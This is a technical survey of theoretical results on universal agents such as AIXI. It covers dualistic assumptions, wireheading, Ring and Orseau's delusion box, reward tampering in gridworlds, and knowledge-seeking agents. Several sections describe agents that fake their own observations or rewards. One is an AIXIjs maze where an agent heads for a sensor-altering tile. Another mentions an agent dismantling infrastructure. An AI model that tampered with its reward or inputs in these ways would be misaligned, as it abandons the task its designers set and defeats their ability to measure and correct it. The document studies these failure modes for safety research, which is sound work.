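# Dualistic assumptions in universal-agent results on self-delusion and self-modification

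## Universal agents and the assumption that they stand outside the world

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that weighs every environment in a very broad class, usually all those that a computer program could simulate, and plans perfectly across them. Nobody could build one, since it would need unlimited computing power, but theorists study universal agents to find out where perfect learning and planning would lead. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the best understood upper limit on machine intelligence.

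The same agents are useful for studying how an intelligent system might go wrong. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what universal agents would do if they could fake their own observations. They argued that an agent seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would fake them, but that an agent seeking only knowledge of its environment would not. Their starting framework, like most theories of rational choice, places the agent outside the world it acts on. Critics call such agents dualistic, after the philosophical view that separates mind from matter. Ring and Orseau called this assumption strong and unrealistic, and went on to relax part of it.

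### How AIXI learns and chooses

In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The reward can be sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the complete record of actions and percepts so far, and it is the only information the agent has. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action.

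AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers all of them at once. Each corresponds to a program q for a universal computer. A program ℓ(q) bits long receives the prior weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the agent starts out favouring simple environments but rules none out. The weighted combination of all these programs is called the mixture, and the environments with non-zero weight make up the agent's hypothesis class. AIXI learns by discarding each program as soon as its output contradicts the history. Hutter points out that noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic programs.

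If m is the last cycle of the agent's life, AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, when the universal machine U runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations o and rewards r. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums that average over what the environment might return alternate with maxima that select the best action at each of the agent's future turns. At every step, the agent therefore plans the whole rest of its life, taking into account what it will learn along the way.

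As a small example of the rule, suppose the agent considers only two programs and has two levers and ten pulls. Under the first program, which is 3 bits long, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives nothing. Under the second, which is 5 bits long, the left lever also gives 0.5 but the right lever gives 1. The raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent initially assigns the programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

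With a single pull left, the agent would choose the left lever, since the right one has an expected reward of only 0.2. With ten pulls, always pulling left yields 5, while pulling right once and then staying with whichever lever has turned out better yields an expected 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, so the agent pulls right. If it receives nothing, the second program contradicts the history, its weight drops to zero, and the agent pulls left for the remaining nine turns. If it receives 1, the first program's weight drops to zero and the agent keeps pulling right. With only three pulls, trying the right lever first would yield an expected 1.4, against 1.5 for always pulling left, so the agent would pull left every time and never learn which program is correct.

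When the hypotheses involve chance, evidence shifts weight between them but may not eliminate any. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's web demonstration of these agents, gives the general rule. The agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept that arrived, then divides by the mixture's probability for that percept. If the second program's right lever paid out nine times in ten, a first pull that yielded nothing would cut that program's weight from 0.2 to about 0.024.

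AIXI gets no bonus for novelty. It explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and Genewein and colleagues observe that it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. Other universal agents use the same machinery with a different objective. Ring and Orseau replace reward with a general utility function over histories. Their knowledge-seeking agent, whose only objective is to learn which environment it is in, differs from AIXI only in that function and in how it weights the future.

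AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over the whole class with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Bayesian agents of this kind typically work well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class. They consider this a weak assumption because the class is so large, but it is considerably stronger for an agent inside the world.

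### Wireheading, self-delusion and self-modification

Wireheading is obtaining reward by manipulating the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares it to laboratory rats that scientists gave direct control over the stimulation of their own reward circuitry. Self-delusion is a broader term for any case in which an agent replaces or distorts its own observations so that its objective looks satisfied, whether or not the objective is a reward. For example, an agent that aims at correct predictions could feed itself a blank screen. Self-modification is when an agent changes its own program, possibly including its objective. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from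 agents that are part of their environment and have versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, so they can in principle reach their own source code.

An agent outside the world can still wirehead or delude itself, because its rewards and observations reach it through the environment. But it cannot modify its own program, which lies outside the environment its actions affect. Early opinion on wireheading was divided. Hutter imagined a robot with an AIXI brain and asked whether it would hack its own reward system, much as people take drugs. He thought it probably would not, because dying early would leave it little long-term reward, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for the opposing argument.

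### Five separation assumptions

The claim that AIXI stands outside its world combines several claims, some of which can be false while others are true. For example, a theorist can let the environment rewrite the agent's code but still assume that an infinitely fast external device runs that code.

The traditional framework assumes that the agent's computation happens outside the environment. The agent is like a person playing a video game, who thinks at the usual speed however slowly the game runs and whatever happens to the character on the screen. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) identifies this as the feature that makes the framework reminiscent of dualism. A real program runs on a chip that draws power and can overheat, and the world keeps changing while it computes. AIXI on a real machine would compute forever and never act. The assumption covers only the agent's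 computation, not its body. Orseau told MIRI that a robot's sensors and limbs can be part of the environment even in the traditional framework, and that the agent can then foresee damage to them.

*Protected code.* Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, which is why Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The choice rule builds in this assumption, since every later maximum in the formula stands for a decision that the same, unaltered agent will take. By contrast, alcohol can change how a person decides as well as what they see, so someone who plans at six o'clock to drive home at midnight may be counting on judgement they will no longer have. Orseau notes that for the traditional framework to apply to a human being, that person would need an unbreakable skull and a brain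 that does not age and is unaffected by drugs, alcohol, heat and magnetic waves. In Orseau's view, software is even more vulnerable than brains because source code is easier to tamper with.

*Protected memory and beliefs.* AIXI remembers its entire history perfectly, and nothing outside it can alter that history. Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it, either by accident (amnesia after a car crash) or on purpose (false memories through hypnosis or suggestion). Because an agent like AIXI derives its beliefs from its history, changing the history also changes the beliefs. In the lever example, suppose the agent has pulled right and received nothing. If that entry is erased, its beliefs return to 0.8 and 0.2, and with enough pulls left, it will try the right lever again as if for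 the first time. Self-delusion is different because it corrupts the agent's observations but leaves the record of them accurate.

AIXI's hypotheses about the world cannot include AIXI itself, or other agents that reason in the same way, because AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. In Leike and Hutter's treatment, these are the lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, ever more closely, without having to determine how close it has come. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI in its usual form, with an endless discounted future, is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. Part of the difficulty is that it is hard to establish when two actions are exactly equally good. They also found a limit computable version that comes within any chosen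 margin of the best value, though it is still uncomputable.

AIXI therefore does not consider worlds that contain AIXI. The same is true of worlds that contain a second AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that theorems no longer apply if they require the true environment to be among those the agent considers. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, AIXI's predictions incur at most a bounded amount more loss than those of any computable predictor, even when AIXI does not consider the true world. But the existing results about how well AIXI acts require it to consider the true world, and when it doesn't, its beliefs can oscillate forever or settle on the wrong causal structure. Whether AIXI would then act badly is unknown. Researchers have since built variants of AIXI that can consider worlds containing agents like themselves.

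AIXI is assumed to be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows the result of every computation, including the output of any program it might write itself. Given only the rules of chess, it would know whether White can force a win, which a person who has learned the same rules does not. The assumption matters because testing a hypothesis against an observation requires knowing what the hypothesis predicts. If the second program in the lever example took a century to run, an ordinary reasoner who pulled the right lever and received nothing could not tell whether that counted against the program. The assumption also bears on self-delusion. Orseau explains informally that a knowledge seeker cannot cheat because it already knows whatever it would write into its own inputs, and so would learn nothing from it.

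### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) developed objections of this sort into a general critique, illustrated with two characters. AIXI is the mathematical model of one of them, Alexei, who is playing a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as an indivisible atom that does not change.

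Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve. Alexei has a function that turns button presses into results, and he looks for the best input. Emmy has no such function, because her action is part of the world she is reasoning about. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take the ten, the standard calculation of what the ten would be worth to her divides zero by zero. In a stricter version, an agent searches for proofs about the consequences of its own actions. Given enough time, it proves that taking the ten would bring it nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid only because the agent never takes the ten, which makes any statement about what follows from taking it true by default.

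Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, let alone of every world she might be in. AIXI learns by ruling out hypotheses until the right one is left, but Emmy's hypotheses may never have included the right one. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, and her parts can change. She can therefore improve herself, but an intended improvement may spoil her goals. Problems can also arise inside her, for instance when a subroutine she assigned to a subgoal pursues it at the expense of everything else.

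From this, Demski and Garrabrant derive four marks of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts resemble the rest of the world. They warn against treating the four as separate. For example, an environment much bigger than the agent might contain copies of it, which would make it unclear where the agent's outputs begin. The five separation assumptions overlap in a similar way. An agent smaller than its environment cannot be logically omniscient or hold a complete list of hypotheses, and an agent made of changeable parts risks having its code and memory altered.

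One could object that all theory idealises, and that nobody ever proposed to run AIXI. "Embedded Agency" accepts that theory idealises, and that if Emmy faced Alexei's problem with less computing power, his solution would be an ideal for her to approximate. But it argues that she faces different kinds of problems, which Alexei never meets and which his solution does not help her solve. That seems right for the two problems discussed above. It is less clearly right for every result about universal agents, since some may depend very little on whether the agent stands outside the world. The survey is informal and does not separate those results from the rest. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as both a foil and an inspiration. They feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

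The argument that a knowledge seeker will not delude itself originally concerned an agent that, like Alexei, stands outside its environment. The agent's resistance to self-delusion may come from its objective, in which case an embedded agent like Emmy should also resist if she wanted only knowledge. Or it may come from the separation between agent and environment, which gives the agent a memory that nobody can edit and a mind that already knows everything it could tell itself. The question is which explanation is correct, and whether the answer depends on which assumption of separation no longer holds.

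## The delusion box: which agents fake their own inputs

Designers often set objectives that leave a shortcut open. If they reward a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, it soon learns that driving in circles earns the most reward. Ring and Orseau thought that a capable agent in the real world would probably find a much more direct shortcut, since it would have considerable control over its immediate surroundings and therefore over its own inputs. They modelled this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, and asked which agents would use the box.

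According to the LessWrong wiki entry *delusion box*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau extended the question to agents that have no reward channel.

### How the box works

The environment consists of an inner environment and the box. Each action also has two components: an ordinary action $a^e_t$, which goes to the inner environment, and a program $d_t$, which goes to the box. The inner environment responds with an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

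$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box runs a program that passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, such as one that alters a single number or one that ignores the world and plays a film. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read this program, so the world never reacts to the deception. They also assume that the agent does not know in advance that its actions have two components, so it has to discover the box by experience, like any other feature of its surroundings.

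*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a more concrete version in a gridworld, where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent is meant to push diamonds there. But it sees only four tiles at a time, and by visiting a special tile it can add a fake diamond that stays in view wherever it goes. It earns the most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

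### Four objectives

Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value. Each has a prior ρ over environments, and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that could have produced the history h. Each also has a utility function u(h) that scores histories and a horizon function that determines how much the score at each future step counts.

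| Agent | Utility after history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Every step up to a fixed horizon of m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its input correctly, otherwise 0 | Every step up to a fixed horizon of m steps, equally |
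| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step exactly m steps ahead |

The goal seeker can reach its goal only once, so all it tries to do is reach it early. The knowledge seeker's utility rises as ρ(h) falls, which happens whenever an observation rules out environments that were still possible. The agent therefore tries to rule out as many environments as it can by a certain time.

### Why three of the agents use the box

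Statement 1 is that the reward seeker will use the box. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on the probability p it assigns to having a box. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone.

Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of not using it. Using the box yields at least p per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Leaving it alone yields at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum. Using the box is certainly better once

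$$p > p\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the average honest reward is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p passes about 0.67. If the average is 0.9, the agent has less to gain and may wait until p passes about 0.91. These are upper limits, so the agent may well start at a lower p. For example, if sending a program had no effect in worlds without a box, the agent would lose nothing by trying, and any positive p would be enough.

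The argument requires p to get that high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for this to happen. AIXI itself might not explore that much, because it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward.

Aslanides built a demonstration maze in which a reward seeker with AIXI's decision rule searched for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile altered the agent's sensors so that every later percept carried the largest reward the software could represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent searched normally until this tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to it. After that, every action earned the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful. Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate wireheading, so it shows what the decision rule implies but not how often an agent would come across a way to alter its sensors.

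For reward seekers, using the delusion box is exactly parallel to wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the rats in the original experiment also took an action, pressing a bar, that directly increased their reward. The other agents have no reward signal, so applying the idea to them is an extrapolation, which Hibbard considers natural.

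Statement 2 is that the goal seeker will use the box too. Its goal depends only on what it observes, so some shortest string of observations would satisfy it, and the box can display that string. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the agent assigns probability p to having a box, a display that takes n steps is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n}$, while an honest route of l steps is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds $2^{\,n-l}$. Suppose its goal is to see a gold coin, which it could find honestly in ten steps or display in one. The threshold is then 1/512, so a 0.2 per cent probability of having a box is enough. If the honest route is as short as the display, the box offers no advantage.

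For the prediction seeker (Statement 3), Ring and Orseau rely on a known result about how many mistakes an ideal predictor makes. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight, so a predictor in environment q makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it learns to predict that environment. Learning that the environment contains a box takes fewer errors than identifying the exact environment, because the environments with a box have more combined weight than any one of them. If the combined weight were $2^{-10}$ and the true environment's weight $2^{-50}$, the agent would need about 10 errors to become convinced that there is a box and about 50 to learn the whole environment. Once convinced, it can program the box to show a blank screen and never make another error.

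The consequences differ in severity. The reward seeker can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it still observes the world. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker to a drug user who can still reason and take in information, and they find the other two agents closer to human addicts.

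### Why the knowledge seeker declines

Suppose an agent knows that it has a delusion box and that the inner environment is a cabinet with three drawers, each containing a black or a white marble. There are eight possible arrangements, all equally likely. If the agent leaves the box alone and opens all three drawers, only one arrangement remains possible, so ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/8 and its utility rises from −1 to −0.125. If it programs the box to show three white marbles whatever the drawers contain, all eight arrangements would produce that display, so it rules out none of them and its utility stays at −1. Programming the box to show an elaborate film would do no better, since all eight would produce the same film.

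Ring and Orseau give this argument in general form as Statement 4. No program the agent sends to the box can reduce ρ(h) below the combined weight of all the environments that contain a box. Observing the inner environment can reduce it further, towards the weight of the true environment alone. An agent that tries to minimize ρ(h) will therefore keep observing.

By this argument, the agent avoids only programs that destroy information, which are the ones the goal seeker and the prediction seeker need. It could still accept a program that distorts what it sees. Swapping black and white, for example, would lose no information, because each arrangement would still produce a different display.

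This 2011 design is the entropy-seeking version of the knowledge-seeking agent, because it values observations that it considered improbable. Aslanides distinguishes two forms of it, both of which score each new percept e by its probability ξ(e) under the agent's mixture of hypotheses. One assigns it a utility of −ξ(e) and the other a utility of −log ξ(e). Their expected values are two measures of how spread out the agent's predictions are:

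$$-\sum_e \xi(e)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_e \xi(e)\log\xi(e)$$

The expression on the right is the Shannon entropy, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A drawer equally likely to hold either colour scores −0.5 on the first measure and 1 bit on the second. A drawer that holds a white marble with 90 per cent probability scores −0.82 and 0.47 bits. A display that the agent has written itself has a probability of 1, so it scores −1 and 0 bits, the lowest possible on each.

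Improbable observations are a good guide to knowledge only if the world is deterministic. In a deterministic world, the agent finds an observation improbable only because most of its hypotheses predicted something else, and the observation rules those hypotheses out. If observations can be random, the agent can mistake noise for information. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, therefore limits Statement 4 to boxes that cannot generate random observations.

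In 2013 Orseau told MIRI that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot fake knowledge. Orseau was not completely sure, but thought that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial objective that an agent cannot fake.

Orseau also explained why the knowledge seeker attaches no value to jumping into a trap where nothing ever changes. If knowledge meant being able to predict every possible future, an agent could gain it this way, because its predictions would be perfect from then on. But the knowledge seeker values finding out which environment it is in, and a trap that always returns the same observation gives it no information about that.

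### How strong the claim is

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorems" and "proofs" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments for the first three statements are not complete proofs, though they take a formal shape. The argument for Statement 4 is the least explicit. It has no inequality showing when the agent would leave the box alone, and Ring and Orseau present it as essentially the reverse of the argument about the prediction seeker.

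Statement 4 also concerns an unusual agent, the "optimal" variant, which already knows the true environment and can therefore foresee the exact result of each action. But it still scores histories by the original prior ρ, so in effect it chooses the observations from which an uninformed observer would learn the most. The agent of real interest has to learn the environment, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect it to behave similarly.

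*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents knowledge seeking as a way to build an agent that needs no teacher to give it rewards. It proves that, in deterministic environments, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that it eventually does as well, by its own standard, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. This result makes the long-run version of Statement 4 more plausible for a learner, but it does not settle what the learner does with the delusion box before then.

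Even for the optimal variant, Statement 4 is only that the agent will not *consistently* use the box. Some use would be reasonable for a learner, since finding out which world it is in includes finding out how the box works. A less welcome possibility is that the agent keeps putting off exploration because its horizon moves forward at every step. Suppose the agent in front of the cabinet cares only about what it will know ten steps from now. Opening three drawers takes three steps, so it can spend the current step on the box without losing anything. At the next step, its target date is one step later, so it can put off the drawers again.

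*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and describes an extreme case of the same problem. Under one utility function, the agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best. A knowledge seeker is less prone to this delay in a rich world than in one with only a few things to learn, because a rich world usually offers more to learn than the agent has time for, and each wasted step means it learns less.

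In their conclusion, Ring and Orseau are less guarded than in Statement 4. They write that the knowledge-seeking agent will not deceive itself by using the box, and that it may be the best suited for building an artificial general intelligence. Their arguments support the narrower claim that, in a deterministic world where much remains to be learned, an ideal knowledge seeker gains nothing from a box that hides the world and loses what it could otherwise have learned.

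### An ordinary environment

The delusion box does not place the agent inside the world, although Ring and Orseau introduced it as a step towards the real world. The inner environment and the box form a single computable program that takes actions and returns observations, so AIXI's hypothesis class already contains it. Ring and Orseau describe the whole as an environment like any other, with the special property that the agent can modify its inputs. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code only later in the same paper.

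All five separation assumptions therefore still hold. The agent can corrupt what it sees, but it remembers every program it sent to the box and takes those programs into account in its beliefs, and nothing interferes with the calculation of its utility.

The name "self-delusion" is thus misleading in one respect. It implies a false belief, but the reward seeker correctly identifies itself as the source of its reward. The agent carries on because its utility function counts reward from any source.

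The knowledge seeker depends on the same protection. It places no value on a film it made itself, because it remembers sending the program and knows that the film would have been the same in every possible inner environment. If it forgot sending the program, it could mistake the film for evidence about the world.

Orseau's explanation, that the agent already knows whatever it would write into its own inputs, also depends on logical omniscience, because it assumes that the agent can foresee what its programs will output. AIXI can do this by assumption, but an agent with limited computing power often cannot. Suppose an agent programs its box to display the digits of π, starting from the trillionth. An omniscient agent assigns probability 1 to the correct digits and learns nothing from them. An agent that cannot compute them in advance might give each of the ten possible digits a probability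 of 1/10, and would then score about 3.3 bits per digit on the entropy-seeking measure. It would learn some arithmetic from the display but nothing about the world outside the box. Knowledge cannot be faked in the sense that no agent can learn about the world from a display that would be the same in every possible world, but only an agent that can foresee the output of its own programs is sure to recognise such a display as worthless.

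### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard did not dispute that a knowledge seeker would leave the box alone, but objected that its utility function and horizon are very specialised, whereas people will want AI systems to pursue many different ends without deluding themselves. In the 2015 book, Hibbard adds that a knowledge seeker is also prone to harmful side effects, like those of a chess-playing machine that dismantles human infrastructure to enlarge its own circuits. Even if it sees the world accurately, a knowledge seeker may do terrible things in order to observe more of it.

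Hibbard's alternative starts from how people avoid the problem. Hibbard cares about the happiness of his dogs even when they are out of sight, and judges from a mental picture of the house that they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television does not disturb this picture, because a viewer who knows it is fiction does not use it to update beliefs about the real world. The proposal is to compute an agent's utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. If the model q leaves several sequences z of hidden states possible, the utility of a history is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities:

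$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

One of Hibbard's two examples shows the difference this makes. A switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random position, on or off. At each step the agent bets on the switch's next position, and it can see the switch unless it overwrites its own observation. An honest agent that has learned the pattern bets correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875.

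Hibbard defines the agent's utility by whether its bet matches the switch in its model of the world. If the agent overwrote its observations, it would soon lose track of the switch and its average utility would drop to 0.5, so it keeps observing the switch. If utility instead depended on whether the bet matched the *observation*, the agent could bet on "on", make its sensor show "on", and score 1 every time. In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable that its sensors never show. Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its observations once it has learned the correct model, but gives only an informal argument that it will learn that model.

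This result is compatible with Statements 1 to 3, because Ring and Orseau's agents compute utility only from their observations, while Hibbard's agent also uses its actions. Hibbard's agent has a model in which overwriting an observation stops it from seeing the world. But the examples count against Orseau's suggestion that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial objective that an agent cannot satisfy by faking its inputs, because betting on a switch, though a modest objective, is not the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake.

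The knowledge seeker keeps one advantage over Hibbard's agent, because its designer does not have to know anything about the world. Hibbard's designer has to describe what matters before the agent has a model in which to find it. A utility function that equals 1 whenever John Smith is healthy works only if the agent's eventual model contains something that matches both "John Smith" and "healthy". If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard concedes that a model-based utility function is impossible for an environment about which designers know nothing. His agent also needs a period of learning before its real objective takes effect, and the 2015 book suggests that the knowledge seeker's utility function, −ρ(h), could guide it during this period.

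Noise can distract the entropy-seeking agent, whereas Hibbard's agent needs some randomness in the world to give it a reason to keep observing. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without further observation, so it would have no reason to prefer real inputs to fake ones.

Hibbard offered two examples and no general theorem. Everitt and colleagues later worked out conditions under which the idea holds more widely. In their version, the reward function takes the agent's beliefs, rather than its observations, as input. They show that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its predictive model if the reward function stays fixed and the agent plans as though it will keep using its current model. An agent that anticipates changes to its model may try to prevent them, because a reward function designed for the old model could assign the wrong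 rewards when applied to the new one.

Two further conditions are harder to meet. The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. The predictive model also has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A programmer who inspected the model and intervened because of its contents would break that condition.

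## Noise as a form of self-delusion

The knowledge seeker that leaves the delusion box alone can still mistake noise for information, even without the box. In the 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent may become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever, and added that one could well consider this self-delusion.

An agent watching static is self-deluded only in a loose sense, because it has not tampered with its sensors and it sees the screen accurately. But like the reward seeker with its box, it keeps scoring well while learning nothing. A box with a source of randomness would make things worse. Opening all three drawers of the marble cabinet can teach the agent 3 bits in total. A box that coloured a single pixel at random from 256 shades of grey would give it 8 bits of surprise at every step, so the agent would leave the drawers shut.

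Hutter's remark that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic programs helps explain the mistake. Each program in such a mixture has its own sequence of coin tosses written into it. When the coin lands heads, the agent eliminates every program that predicted tails, which together hold half of the remaining weight. Twenty tosses cut the weight to about a millionth, whereas the cabinet can only cut it to an eighth. The agent does learn which of these programs match its history, but this only gives it a list of past tosses, which doesn't help it predict the next one.

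A chance that the world will end can mislead the entropy-seeking agent in a similar way. Suppose it is in one of two equally likely environments. One action reveals which one it is in but ends the world nine times out of ten. Another action ends the world half the time and otherwise returns the same observation in both environments. Unless the agent rescales its probabilities to allow for the possible ending, it values the revealing action at 0.43 bits and the uninformative one at 0.5, so it takes the uninformative one.

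### Valuing a change in beliefs

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a knowledge seeker for worlds with chance. This information-gain version values what an observation does to its beliefs. The entropy of its weights w over the environments ν measures how unsure it is about which one it is in. The information gain from a percept e is the resulting drop in entropy:

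$$IG(e) = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e)$$

The agent picks the actions with the highest expected gain over its horizon. Its technical name, KL-KSA, refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The expected gain equals the average divergence between what each environment predicts and what the agent's mixture ξ predicts. An identity from information theory relates this to the logarithmic form of the entropy-seeking objective:

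$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)}_{\text{expected surprise}} = \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

The noise term is the surprise that would remain, on average, even if the agent knew which environment it was in. The 2011 agent values all expected surprise, which is the sum of noise and information gain, while the 2013 agent values only the information gain.

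Suppose an agent can either toss a coin it knows is fair or look at a card on which someone has written 0 or 1. Every toss gives one bit of surprise but no information gain, because the agent's beliefs about the world stay the same. The first look at the card gives one bit of surprise and one bit of information gain, and later looks give neither.

Over ten steps, the entropy-seeking agent scores 10 whether it tosses the coin every time or looks at the card once and tosses nine times, so it has no preference between the two. If the card is one step's walk away, the agent never looks, because walking there would use a step it could have used for a toss. The information-gain agent walks to the card and reads it, and then has no reason to prefer any action over another.

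Many real sources mix noise with information. One example is a coin that lands on one side 90 per cent of the time, but the agent does not know which one. The table gives expected values in bits.

| What the agent watches | Surprise at first look | Information gain at first look | Surprise per look in the long run | Total information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
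| Hidden fixed bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin with a 90 per cent bias in an unknown direction | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |

The expected gain from the biased coin drops to 0.21 bits on the second toss and keeps shrinking. A toss can even have a negative gain. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the agent loses the 0.53 bits it had gained and is as unsure as it was at the start.

The new objective alone would not stop the agent from valuing noise. If every hypothesis is deterministic and specifies the outcome of each coin toss, the noise term is zero and the information-gain agent values the television exactly as its predecessor did. To lose interest, the agent needs a hypothesis under which the coin is fair, so Orseau and colleagues let it consider stochastic environments. Dividing the same mixture into different hypotheses changes what a knowledge-seeking agent finds interesting, even though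 it leaves the mixture's predictions unchanged.

Orseau thought the new agent would probably behave better even in deterministic worlds. It would not be a "monomaniac" and might leave one source of information to explore elsewhere before coming back. By the identity above, the logarithmic form of the old objective already agrees with information gain in such worlds. Any improvement must therefore be over the original utility, −ρ(h), or come from a different weighting of the future.

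### What the agent provably learns and avoids

The definition works for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior. Orseau and colleagues focus on the class of all computable ones, with a prior like AIXI's. The true environment must be in the class. The total gain must also be finite, which theorists ensure by limiting the horizon, discounting the future or choosing a prior with finite entropy.

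Under such conditions, the information-gain agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour, but it can stay wrong forever about alternatives it never tries. In the lever example with three pulls left, AIXI never tries the right lever. The information-gain agent would pull it at once, for an expected gain of 0.72 bits, because it already knows what the left lever does. An experiment has value for this agent as long as it would settle an open question.

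An agent can predict correctly without having identified its environment. For example, no observation made before next Tuesday can rule out the hypothesis that emeralds are green until then and blue afterwards. The agent may never eliminate every hypothesis of this kind.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent does not consider noise to be information, though it may still watch a noisy screen at first. Suppose it thinks the screen is equally likely to show random bits or to repeat some fixed ten-bit message. Each of the first ten bits then has an expected information gain of half a bit, because it might be part of a message. If the screen is random, the bits from the eleventh on soon fail to repeat the first ten, and the agent loses interest. An agent that considers all computable patterns has many more to exclude, so it may watch for a long time before it stops.

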